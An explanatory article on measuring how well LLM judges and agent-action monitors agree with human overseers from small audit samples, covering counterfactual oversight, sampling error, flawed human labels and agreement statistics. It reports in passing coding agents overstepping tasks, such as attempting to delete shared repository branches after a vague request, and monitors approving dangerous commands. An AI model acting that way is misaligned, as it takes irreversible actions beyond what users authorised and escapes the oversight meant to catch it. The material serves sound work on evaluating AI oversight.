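# Estimating how well a learned overseer model agrees with humans from a small sample of human labels

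## A model that predicts its overseer, and the people who check it

A learned overseer model is a machine-learning model that predicts what a human overseer would decide about a case and then decides in that person's place. We call this model a judge, and its decision on one case, such as "allow" or "block", a verdict. Companies and researchers use judges because software now produces posts, answers and commands faster than people can read them, and a model can review them all at a fraction of the cost of human review.

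The arrangement works to the extent that the judge's verdicts match what people would have decided, which can't be determined from the verdicts alone. Checking requires a person to decide some of the cases from scratch, so that the two decisions can be compared. Sending a case to a person for this purpose is called an audit. The person's decision is called a human label and serves as the reference for that case. Human labels are expensive, which is why the judge exists, so only a few cases can be audited. Working out how much a few hundred labels can establish about a hundred thousand verdicts is a statistical sampling problem.

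### The human in the counterfactual loop

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped pioneer training models from human feedback, describes a simple version of this idea in an undated blog post, *Human in counterfactual loop*. People usually discuss machines that run unsupervised, machines that do what a human tells them, and machines that a human watches and may override. Christiano adds a fourth arrangement. Each time the system needs human feedback, it flips a biased coin, which in his example comes up heads with a probability of 0.001%. The system consults a human only if it lands heads, and the human gets the relevant context and may answer long after the system has acted. On every flip, the system predicts what the human would say if the coin came up heads, and it uses that prediction as though the human had said it.

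The coin gives the prediction a definite meaning. "What would the human have said?" is hard to pin down because it is about something that never happened. But as long as the system cannot foresee the flip, the question becomes an ordinary conditional forecast of what the human will answer if the coin lands heads. Sometimes it does land heads, and the forecast can then be compared with the human's actual answer.

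Christiano's case for the scheme is mostly about time. One person can oversee many machines, and no machine has to wait for an answer. Because the answer may come late, the person can spend hours on a case that the machine settled in seconds. A group could even fill the role, with "democracy-in-the-loop" as his extreme example. He also gives two reasons why the probability of consulting a person should not fall to zero. People who never get a case forget what they are supposed to do, though he thinks very little practice would prevent that. The predictor also needs data. A sophisticated one could infer a good deal from other evidence (for example, that someone who asks for care with the boxes will object to a plan that drops them), while a weak one may have to consult its overseer regularly.

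Christiano argues that with a strong predictor, any failure of the system is either a prediction error or a failure that would also have occurred under human oversight. An audit that compares the predictor's verdicts with human labels can expose prediction errors, but not mistakes that the human shares, because the labels contain the same mistakes. Christiano concedes that the predictor is a new point of failure, but considers it a minor addition to the many that human oversight already has. That claim is easier to accept for the excellent predictors he had in mind than for an arbitrary model in use today, whose error rate somebody has to measure.

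His follow-up, *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, recasts the scheme as ordinary machine learning in which people label a random subset of cases. Each case is picked only after the system has decided it, so the system cannot treat the checked cases differently. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, added the condition that the person who labels a case may see the question but must not be influenced by the model's answer, so reading the model's verdict first and then approving it does not produce an independent label.

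### Where judges already stand in for people

Developers often have a language model score another model's answers against a rubric, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, cites early work in which strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat, and later work in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. The human check on a judge can be small. *MetaSteer* (2026), a paper on steering the behaviour of language models, supports its use of a judge with 50 outputs that one postgraduate student also scored. A judge may also pass on one kind of material and fail on another. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, a judge met a formal standard for replacing a human reviewer on solutions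 written by people, but missed it on solutions written by language models, when compared with a single expert's grades. Developers also use judges in training. They fit a reward model to people's choices between answers, then use its scores to train another model on answers that mostly no person reads.

Content moderation has moved the same way. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model at the image-sharing company Pinterest that labels over a million items a day, of which people check a random subsample. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has gone further and lets models enforce its rules. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that language models had already replaced half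 of all human review requests, and that Meta planned to replace nine in ten for some types of content by the end of 2026. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to compare every system with its most experienced reviewers before the system makes real decisions. But *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) relays interviews with the Guardian in which staff called the change a mess and described wrongful removals, especially in languages other than English. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. The two accounts are hard to compare because the staff anecdotes don't show how often mistakes happen, and Meta gave its percentages without a sample size or a margin of error.

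The newest use of a judge is to check the actions of an agent, a model that carries out a task by running commands on a computer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's system. Its coding agent works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it needs no permission, and a separate model approves or denies any action that crosses the boundary. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The judge reviewed the other 720, approved 713 and denied 7. After these denials, the agent found a safer route four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Handing a case from the judge to a person to decide is called escalation. Sessions under this system stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often than under manual approval. Claude Code, a rival tool, has used a similar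 check by default for most individual subscribers since August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Those counts show how rarely the judge interrupts, but not how many of the 713 approvals a careful person would have refused. Real internal traffic contains too few dangerous actions to test on, which also makes it hard to audit. OpenAI therefore tested for dangerous approvals mainly on synthetic cases, where the judge denied 90.3% of the actions in which an agent overstepped its task.

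### An invented month of 100,000 actions

An invented example, with every count fixed in advance, makes the difficulty concrete. A judge rules on 100,000 agent actions in a month. If a person also decided every one of them, the results would be these:

| | Human would block | Human would allow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge blocks | 1,500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Judge allows | 1,500 | 96,500 | 98,000 |
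| Total | 3,000 | 97,000 | 100,000 |

The auditor knows only the right-hand column, since the judge's verdicts are on file. Filling in the rest would take 100,000 human labels, but the budget covers only 400.

With Christiano's coin, a person would review about one of the month's 100,000 actions. The judge and the human differ on 2% of them (2,000), so the auditor would wait about four years on average to see the first disagreement. The coin is meant to give the predictor something real to predict. Measuring how well it predicts takes more labels, and collecting 400 a month requires an audit probability (the known chance that a given case goes to a person) of 0.4%, which is 400 times Christiano's.

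### Sample, estimate, standard error, interval

Suppose the auditor picks the sample of 400 actions at random, so that each of the 100,000 has the same chance of selection. The share of the sample on which the human label differs from the verdict estimates the disagreement rate, which is the share of all 100,000 on which the two would differ. The true rate is 2%, so a sample contains eight disagreements on average, but any one sample will probably contain a different number. Five disagreements would give an estimate of 1.25% and twelve would give 3%, even though the judge and the month's work are the same in both cases.

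The standard error is the typical size of this luck of the draw. For a share *p* and a random sample of *n* cases it is

√( *p* (1 − *p*) / *n* ),

which for *p* = 0.02 and *n* = 400 comes to 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points. The auditor does not know *p* and puts the estimate in its place. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many labels, 1,600 instead of 400. The number of actions hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of them: 400 labels would measure a 2% disagreement rate about as precisely in ten million actions as in 100,000.

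A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. The usual 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. A sample with eight disagreements gives a range of about 0.6% to 3.4%, one with five gives 0.2% to 2.3%, and one with twelve gives 1.3% to 4.7%. All three ranges contain the true 2%. The "95%" describes how the method performs over many samples. Meta's *Precision* (2025), which explains how the company estimates the accuracy of its removals, says that if Meta took the measurement 100 times with different samples, it would expect the range to contain the true number 95 times.

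The other five times, the auditor can't tell from the data that the interval has missed the true rate. For example, an auditor who happens to draw only three disagreements gets an interval that ends at 1.6%, below the true rate. That interval also starts slightly below zero, which is impossible for a rate. The simple formula is crude when the count is this small, and its intervals miss the true rate more often than they should. They also don't account for labelers' mistakes. Because people make such mistakes, Meta sometimes has two people review the same item, with a third to break ties.

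### Four questions for one sample

In the invented month, the judge and the human agree 98% of the time, and 400 labels are enough to estimate that rate to within one or two percentage points. The agreement rate is the easiest to estimate of the four things an auditor may want to know, but it can mislead on its own.

An operator worried about dangerous actions will care more about how often the judge misses actions a human would block. Here it misses half of them, 1,500 of 3,000. Agreement is still 98% because nearly all of it comes from harmless actions that both would allow. The miss rate is also much harder to measure, because the human would block only about 12 of the 400 sampled actions. A share of one half estimated from 12 cases has a standard error of 14 points, so the interval runs from roughly 22% to 78%.

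Checking only the actions the judge blocked would not reveal the ones it missed. In the example, 1,500 of its 2,000 blocks are right, and an auditor could establish that 75% very precisely without seeing a single missed action. Facebook (2021) reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems had found over 97% before any user flagged it, but added that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports that about 91% of enforcement actions on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct, and these figures don't measure what was missed either.

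Sometimes the auditor wants to know the true human block rate, which is the share of all actions that a person would stop, rather than how good the judge is. In the invented month, counting the judge's verdicts gives 2%, but the true rate is 3%. Moderators call the corresponding figure prevalence. Facebook (2019) described estimating it by sampling content that people had seen and labelling how much of it should not have been there. The measure counts views, so a post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one. In the invented month, 400 human labels on their own put the human block rate between about 1.3% and 4.7%.

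Comparing two months to see whether any of these numbers has changed involves sampling error from both months. If the disagreement rate rose from 2% to 3%, the expected number of disagreements in the sample would go from eight to twelve, but the standard error of the difference would be 1.1 points, larger than the rise. In most months, the auditor could not tell such a rise from chance. Dobi and colleagues describe a system at Pinterest that alerts the person on call only when a weekly shift exceeds a minimum detectable size set for each policy.

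A change too large to be due to chance can have several causes. Meta reported that between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% because of world events, while that of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% because the company had used language models to address gaps in enforcement. Earlier, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram had risen from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta attributed this apparent rise to new training and workflows for reviewers, which had changed how they labelled the samples.

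## Whose judgment the model is meant to match

In the invented month, "the human" was one person whose decision settled each case. Real overseers disagree with one another, and the same person decides differently in a hurry than after an hour's thought. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident that shows why this matters. A user asked the coding agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and tried to delete them.

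"What the human would decide" can mean several things, and a judge can match one of them while failing another. Suppose a user makes a vague request and an agent responds by trying to delete branches from a shared repository. A user who approves requests out of habit would allow the deletion. An experienced engineer would probably stop it, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A panel of five engineers might split three to two, and a majority vote would hide that disagreement. Someone with time to ask the branches' owners could learn that nobody needed them and allow the deletion. Anthropic's written policy blocks it because the request was vague and the action irreversible.

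Christiano's scheme tends to favour the slow, deliberate answer, because his overseer may reply long after the system has acted. That is also the most expensive kind of label. Companies more often write a policy and train people to apply it, so each label is one person's reading of the policy. A policy can deliberately go against what users like. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) drew up a code for chatbots in *EUDAIMONIA*, with input from psychologists and trust-and-safety staff. The code forbids unrequested flattery and claims to have feelings, which users tend to rate highly. A judge that predicted users' ratings would therefore pass many replies that break the code. Their judge applies the code instead, and the ranking of the chatbots hardly changed when they replaced the judge's model with ones from two other companies. All three models could still misread a rule in the same way, so people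 have to check a sample here too.

### A judge that disagreed with the people it replaced

Claude Code originally asked its users to approve each command that could do harm. Its auto mode gives that decision to a judge with more than twenty rules about what to block and instructions for deciding whether the user really authorised an action. Users approved 93% of the prompts by Anthropic's first count, and 97% by the count it published in August 2026. By the later count, a judge that approved everything would have agreed with users 97% of the time.

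Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, so they were willing to say no when they were paying attention. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the approval prompts.

To find out what users would do with a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it had no effect beyond the vendor's record. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, and the judge blocked 937 of the same 1,053. Anthropic also reports that the judge blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers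 blocked 6 that the judge allowed. Subtraction gives the other two cells:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Judge allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The judge and the testers made the same decision on 137 + 110 = 247 commands, or about 23%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.02, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. An auditor who used the testers' decisions as the reference would conclude that the judge was useless.

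That conclusion would be wrong, because every planted command was dangerous and should have been blocked. In 800 of the 806 disagreements, the tester made the mistake. A judge that approved every command would have agreed with the testers 86% of the time but blocked none of them. The testers were also an unstable reference, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the judge's block rate stayed flat.

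The study has limits. Anthropic sells the product and commissioned the test. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, although knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Because every planted command was dangerous, a judge that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The evidence on harmless actions comes from Anthropic's earlier article, in which the judge wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a set of 10,000 real actions from the company's staff.

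Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, so this comparison has no human judgments as a reference.

The judge looks much less impressive when compared with attentive people. Anthropic had earlier collected 52 real actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, and the version of the judge in use at the time let 17% of them through. The company wrote that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reads every command carefully, and that on high-stakes systems it is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review". So the judge is far better than a typical tester and probably worse than a careful engineer. An operator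 who reports only its "agreement with humans" leaves out which humans, and readers need to know that to interpret the number.

### Cases with more than one reasonable answer

Unlike the planted commands, many real cases have no single right answer, even for careful people, because the instructions allow more than one reading. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most labelling forms hide it by making the rater pick one answer, which the paper calls forced choice. The alternative is a response set, in which the rater ticks every answer that seems reasonable.

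Suppose 100 people must say whether a comment is toxic, and 40 say yes and 60 say no. All 60 may think "no" is the only reasonable answer, or 50 of them may have found either answer acceptable and settled on "no". A judge that suppresses the comment contradicts 60 people in the first case and 10 in the second, but the recorded answers are the same in both. Guerdan and colleagues prove that whenever the form offers fewer answers than raters may have in mind, infinitely many patterns of opinion fit the same forced choices.

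This can lead a developer to pick the wrong judge. An earlier version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) compared five language models on a public set of online comments. Raters had marked each comment as "very toxic", "toxic", or "not toxic or hard to say". The data didn't show how many raters who chose the last label would also have accepted "toxic", so the comparison used several possible values. A judge counted as good if it suppressed a comment when at least half of the raters would accept that it was toxic.

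If none of the last group would have accepted the label, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was right on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. If 40% of them would have, Mistral Small was right on every comment and Sonnet 3.5 on only 42%. Agreement with the majority's forced choices favoured Sonnet 3.5 in both cases. The models are old and the 40% is an assumption, but a newer judge wouldn't fix the problem, because the form didn't record whether the last group would have accepted the label. In the published version, which covers 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets.

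A simple fix is to add a "maybe" option and instruct raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable, which a yes-or-no form cannot record. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, one rating per item with this option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item without it. In an audit of agent actions, the option would separate the judge's clear mistakes from verdicts that a careful person could also have reached.

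### Whether the judge fits in among the humans

When people disagree with one another, no judge can agree with all of them, so a raw agreement rate needs a baseline for comparison. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares the judge with individual members of a panel. At least three people label the same random sample of 50 to 100 items. The tester then leaves out one person, say Ann, and checks whether her label or the judge's verdict better matches the remaining panel's labels on each item. If the others all blocked an action, and the judge blocked it but Ann allowed it, the judge wins that item. If the judge and Ann gave the same answer, they tie.

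Let ρ_judge be the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as Ann, and ρ_Ann the share on which Ann did at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both. The judge beats Ann if the data show, at the usual 5% significance level, that

ρ_judge > ρ_Ann − ε,

where ε is a handicap in the judge's favour because it costs less than a person. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 when the panel consists of crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs most. The tester repeats the comparison for each member of the panel, corrects for having run several tests, and passes the judge if it beats at least half of them.

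The result can depend on the handicap ε. If the judge ties with Ann on 80 of 100 items, wins 8 and loses 12, then ρ_judge is 0.88 and ρ_Ann is 0.92. The judge clearly beats her when ε = 0.2, but 100 items are too few to show that it does when ε = 0.1, because the 0.04 gap between the two scores has a standard error of about 0.045.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some style of prompt. Results also varied within a dataset. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on features of colour but struggled with shape, such as an irregular border.

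A judge that passes resembles the panel, but the panel may be wrong. Calderon and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no labels, a judge gets the best possible score by always giving the panel's majority answer. With a panel drawn from Anthropic's 1,053 testers, a judge would therefore have scored higher by approving dangerous commands.

The test also needs the same people to label every item, which is rarely possible in audits with rotating staff. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. The method repeatedly draws a random set of items with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the judge's verdict, and measures how well the labels agree before and after the swap. The judge passes if the data show that the swap raises disagreement by less than a set margin, which is 10% by default. About 100 items are often enough.

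Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 pairings, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. Replacement therefore still failed more often than it succeeded in November 2026. Omar and colleagues advise against running the test when people barely agree among themselves (below 0.2 on a chance-corrected scale), because there is too little shared judgment to preserve. They also warn that a judge can pass while disagreeing with a minority group of labellers.

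A simpler check is to report human–human agreement alongside judge–human agreement. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to classify how chatbots reply when a user disputes their answer. The judge agreed with an expert on 82.2% of labels in a sample of 320 replies, with a kappa of 0.67. Two experts agreed with each other on 77.5% of labels in a subset of 100, with a kappa of 0.58. The human–human figure is uncertain by several points because the subset is small, but the judge's agreement with an expert was at least in the same range as a second expert's.

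Overall agreement rates hide a weakness in the judge on one question, which asked whether the chatbot had kept, softened, dropped or replaced its original claim. On the replies where both experts gave the same answer, the judge matched them only 45% of the time, even though its overall agreement with the expert on this question (71%) was similar to the agreement between the two experts (69%). Merging the four answers into "kept" and "dropped" raised the 45% to 85%, so the judge seems to have drawn the line between keeping and softening a claim in a different place from the experts.

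When human raters agree closely with each other, a judge's failure to match them can't be blamed on disagreement among the raters. In Tiwari (2026), *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, nine people scored 300 short answers from 0 to 100, and their scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. Two small judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the human average, and scored the answers 23 and 10 points too high.

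### When the human label is wrong

An audit counts a disagreement against the judge even when the labeller made the mistake. Labellers are especially likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have documented it in airport baggage screening and radiology. A similar effect may explain why the testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as they saw more harmless prompts.

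Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, ran a field experiment on this with 290 users of a medical labelling app. The users judged whether images of white blood cells showed a blast, a cancerous cell. For everyone, 20% of the images awaiting a label showed blasts. But a third of the images each user saw came from a separate pool with known answers, and the app gave feedback on those. Blasts made up 20% of the feedback images in one half of the experiment and 50% in the other.

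When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, individual users missed roughly 35–40% of the blasts and mistook 10–15% of the healthy cells for blasts. When blasts made up 50%, users missed fewer of them but raised more false alarms. The images awaiting labels did not differ, so changing the share of blasts in the app's feedback had changed the human labels.

Taking a majority vote doesn't always help. In a laboratory experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, only 10% of the images showed blasts, and students missed 51.1% of them. Majorities of seven missed even more. Votes cancel out mistakes only if each voter is right more than half the time. If everyone independently catches 40% of the blasts, a majority of three catches about 35%. In the field experiment, it worked better to ask users for a probability instead of a yes or no, and then adjust the answers using the images with known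 labels. In the groups whose feedback contained 20% blasts, this cut the share of blasts missed by a crowd of nine from 28% to about 9%.

In the invented month, a careful person would block only 3% of actions, so labellers have even less to find. Take that careful person as the true reference, with a true disagreement rate of 2%, and suppose the labellers get a random 1% of actions wrong, whatever the judge decided. If *d* is the true disagreement rate and *e* the labellers' error rate, the audit will on average find

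*d* (1 − *e*) + (1 − *d*) *e* = 0.02 × 0.99 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 2.96%.

The audit overstates the disagreement rate by almost half, because the labellers' mistakes fall mainly on the 98,000 actions that the judge got right. The labellers mislabel 1% of actions, so even a perfect judge would appear to disagree with them 1% of the time.

Now suppose that the labellers never block a harmless action but miss 40% of the actions a careful person would block. The judge blocked 1,500 of those actions, and the labellers' misses turn 600 of them into false disagreements. The judge let the other 1,500 through, and the misses hide 600 of those real disagreements. The measured disagreement rate stays at 2%, but only because the two groups happen to be the same size. The measured human block rate falls from 3% to 1.8%, and a full review would uncover only 900 of the judge's 1,500 missed actions.

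Errors that the judge and the labellers share are worse. If the labellers overlooked the same 1,500 actions as the judge, only the 500 actions the judge wrongly blocked would count as disagreements. The measured disagreement rate would be 0.5%, and the judge would seem to miss nothing. Some shared errors are likely when developers have trained the judge on the same labellers' past decisions.

Collecting more labels doesn't remove any of this. If the true disagreement rate is 2% and a random 1% of labels are wrong, a typical sample of 400 gives an interval of about 1.3% to 4.6%, but a typical sample of 10,000 gives 2.6% to 3.3%, which excludes the true rate. To learn how often the labellers err, the auditor can slip actions with known answers into their queue, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands among its testers' prompts. If the labellers get feedback on those actions, the auditor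 should keep their mix the same from month to month, since changing it could shift the measured disagreement rate even if the judge hasn't changed.

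## Agreement rates, kappa and what they hide

Even with flawless labels, an auditor has to choose which measure to report. The agreement rate barely separates the judge in the invented month (98%) from a judge that allowed everything (97%). Statisticians have devised several other measures, and some separate these two judges much better than others.

### Measures for two verdicts

All the measures are calculated from four shares of the month's actions. Let *a* be the share that both the judge and the human would block (1.5%), *b* the share that only the judge blocks (0.5%), *c* the share that only the human would block (1.5%), and *d* the share that both would allow (96.5%). The judge blocks *j* = *a* + *b* = 2% of actions, the human would block *h* = *a* + *c* = 3%, and their average is *m* = 2.5%. The agreement rate is *A* = *a* + *d* = 98%.

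For Cohen's kappa, the auditor first works out the agreement expected by chance. If the judge and the human had each handed out their blocks at random, both would have blocked 0.06% of actions and both would have allowed 95.06%. The expected agreement is therefore

*E* = *jh* + (1 − *j*)(1 − *h*) = 95.12%,

and kappa is the share of the remaining gap that the judge closes:

κ = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*) = 2.88 / 4.88 = 0.59.

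Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreements instead. It pools the verdicts and the human labels, works out how often two random picks from the pool would differ, and compares that with the actual disagreement rate. Apart from a small-sample adjustment,

α = 1 − (*b* + *c*) / (2*m*(1 − *m*)) = 1 − 2 / 4.875 = 0.59.

When two raters block at similar rates, alpha and kappa are nearly equal. Auditors with rotating staff may prefer alpha because it allows missing labels and any number of raters. Its weakness, according to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025), is that it doesn't distinguish systematic bias from random error.

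Gwet's AC1, named after the statistician Kilem Gwet, has the same form as kappa but puts chance agreement at 2*m*(1 − *m*), which is only 4.875% here and can never exceed 50%. AC1 is then (98 − 4.875) / (100 − 4.875) = 0.98. Pearson's correlation, with a block coded as 1 and an allow as 0, is

(*ad* − *bc*) / √( *j*(1 − *j*) *h*(1 − *h*) ) = 0.60.

These measures treat the judge and the human alike, whereas sensitivity and specificity take the human label as the reference. Sensitivity is the share of the human's blocks that the judge also blocks, *a* / *h* = 50%. Specificity is the share of the human's allows that the judge also allows, *d* / (1 − *h*) = 99.5%. Youden's J is their sum minus one, or 0.49. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts carry no information.

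| Measure | Judge in the invented month | Judge that allows everything |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 98% | 97% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.59 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Correlation | 0.60 | undefined |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 0% |
| Specificity | 99.5% | 100% |
| Youden's J | 0.49 | 0 |

Kappa, alpha and J all give low scores to the judge that allows everything. AC1 is barely better than raw agreement at identifying this judge as poor, although researchers often recommend it for lopsided data like these.

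### The kappa paradox

They recommend it because kappa changes with the base rate even when the judge doesn't. Suppose the agents become safer, so that a human would block only 300 of 100,000 actions. The judge still catches half of them and still wrongly blocks about 0.5% of the harmless ones. Its agreement with the human rises to 99.3%, but its kappa drops from 0.59 to 0.31. The agreement expected by chance has risen to 99.0%, which leaves little room for improvement, and the judge's 514 wrong blocks now far outnumber its 150 right ones.

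| Human block rate | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 99.3% | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 3% | 98.0% | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 74.7% | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

Kappa can be low even when agreement is high, if raters put nearly everything in one or two categories. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials. Their agreement on whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities was 84%, but their kappa was 0.04, because nearly all the trials had randomised individuals. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal summaries, two annotators gave the same score 78.6% of the time on one question and never differed by more than a point. Their kappa was −0.11, because both gave almost everything a 4 or a 5.

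It is tempting to blame the paradox for every low kappa. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their boundaries, does so for one judge whose kappa was 0.85 on a file-reading measure but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare kinds of violation. That explanation is incomplete. With two verdicts, kappa can be rewritten as

κ = 2*h*(1 − *h*) J / ( *h*(1 − *j*) + *j*(1 − *h*) ),

so kappa and J always have the same sign. Rarity can shrink a positive kappa towards zero, but it can't make it negative. A kappa just below zero means that, in that sample, the judge was no more likely to flag a violation when the human saw one. The sample may have contained too few violations to tell, but in that case the high agreement rate is no evidence that the judge can find them.

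*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which analyses social media comments about AI harms, reports a kappa of exactly zero on subsets where one annotator gave every item the same answer. AC1 stayed high, which the paper takes as a sign of strong reliability. But the judge that allows everything also gets a kappa of zero and a high AC1, even though it cannot tell actions apart. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) explains that the "chance" in these formulas follows from an assumption about how raters would behave without any real agreement. Replacing kappa with AC1 changes that assumption, and therefore changes the quantity being estimated. Zec and colleagues suggest that it might always be appropriate to use AC1, but that would be poor advice for an auditor looking for rare dangerous actions.

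### The case for J, and what it leaves out

In the table above, J stays at 0.49 because sensitivity and specificity each describe one group of actions, and the relative size of the two groups doesn't enter into either. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give a further reason to use J when a judge's verdicts serve to compare the systems it judges. If the true block rate is *x*, the judge's block rate is

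*y* = sensitivity × *x* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *x*).

When *x* changes, *y* changes by J times as much. In the invented month, a rise in the human block rate from 3% to 4% would raise the judge's from 2.00% to about 2.49%. A judge with a J of zero would block at the same rate in both cases. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, ranks judges in the same order as J and is easier to read because it runs from 0 to 1.

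Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of them violations. Judge A caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B caught 47 and raised 69. B was right more often (90% against 85%), but A had the higher J (0.61 against 0.49), and they call A the better judge. In 75% of their simulations, the judge with the best balanced accuracy was also the one that ranked systems most accurately, compared with 68% for the judge with the best raw accuracy. They drew the simulated judges' error rates at random between 0 and 1, so many of the judges were far worse than any a company would use.

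A's higher J is also not enough to make it the better instrument, because its extra false alarms add noise to its block rate and make changes harder to detect. On these counts, the two judges would need almost the same number of verdicts, within about 2%, to detect a small change in the violation rate.

J also doesn't measure how much harm each kind of mistake does. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that choosing a medical test's threshold by maximising J implicitly assigns a weight to each kind of error, and that the weights depend on how common the disease is. In the invented month, one missed action lowers J by 1/3,000 and one wrong block lowers it by 1/97,000, so a miss counts as much as 32 wrong blocks. If only 300 actions deserved blocking, a miss would count as much as 332, but an operator's losses from a deleted database don't grow tenfold when such accidents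 become rarer. In Collot and colleagues' example, A catches 16 more violations than B but raises 64 more false alarms, so A is the better choice for someone who would accept at least four false alarms to catch one more violation.

A judge's J does not depend on the base rate, but it can still differ from one set of answers to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark two models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark. In mathematics, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.64 on answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.67 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology the figures were 0.18 and 0.53, a gap too large to be explained by sampling error. Mistral Large, a judge from a different company, showed a similar gap (0.09 and 0.38), so the cause was apparently that some answers were harder to mark, rather than that a Gemma judge overlooks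 another Gemma model's errors. A J measured on one agent's actions may therefore be wrong for another's, and an auditor who reports it should also report sensitivity and specificity and name the cases they came from.

### How wide the interval on kappa is

A simple approximation to kappa's standard error divides that of the agreement rate by the gap between expected and perfect agreement:

√( *A*(1 − *A*) / *n* ) / (1 − *E*).

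With 100 labels and the invented month's rates, this comes to 0.014 / 0.0488 = 0.29. The 95% interval is 0.59 ± 0.56, or 0.03 to 1.15, although kappa can't exceed 1. With 400 labels, the interval is still 0.31 to 0.87, and narrowing it to ±0.05 would take more than 12,000 labels. Researchers usually describe a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate" agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial" and anything higher as "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that the statisticians who proposed these terms acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary. The interval from 100 labels includes values in all three bands and the two below them.

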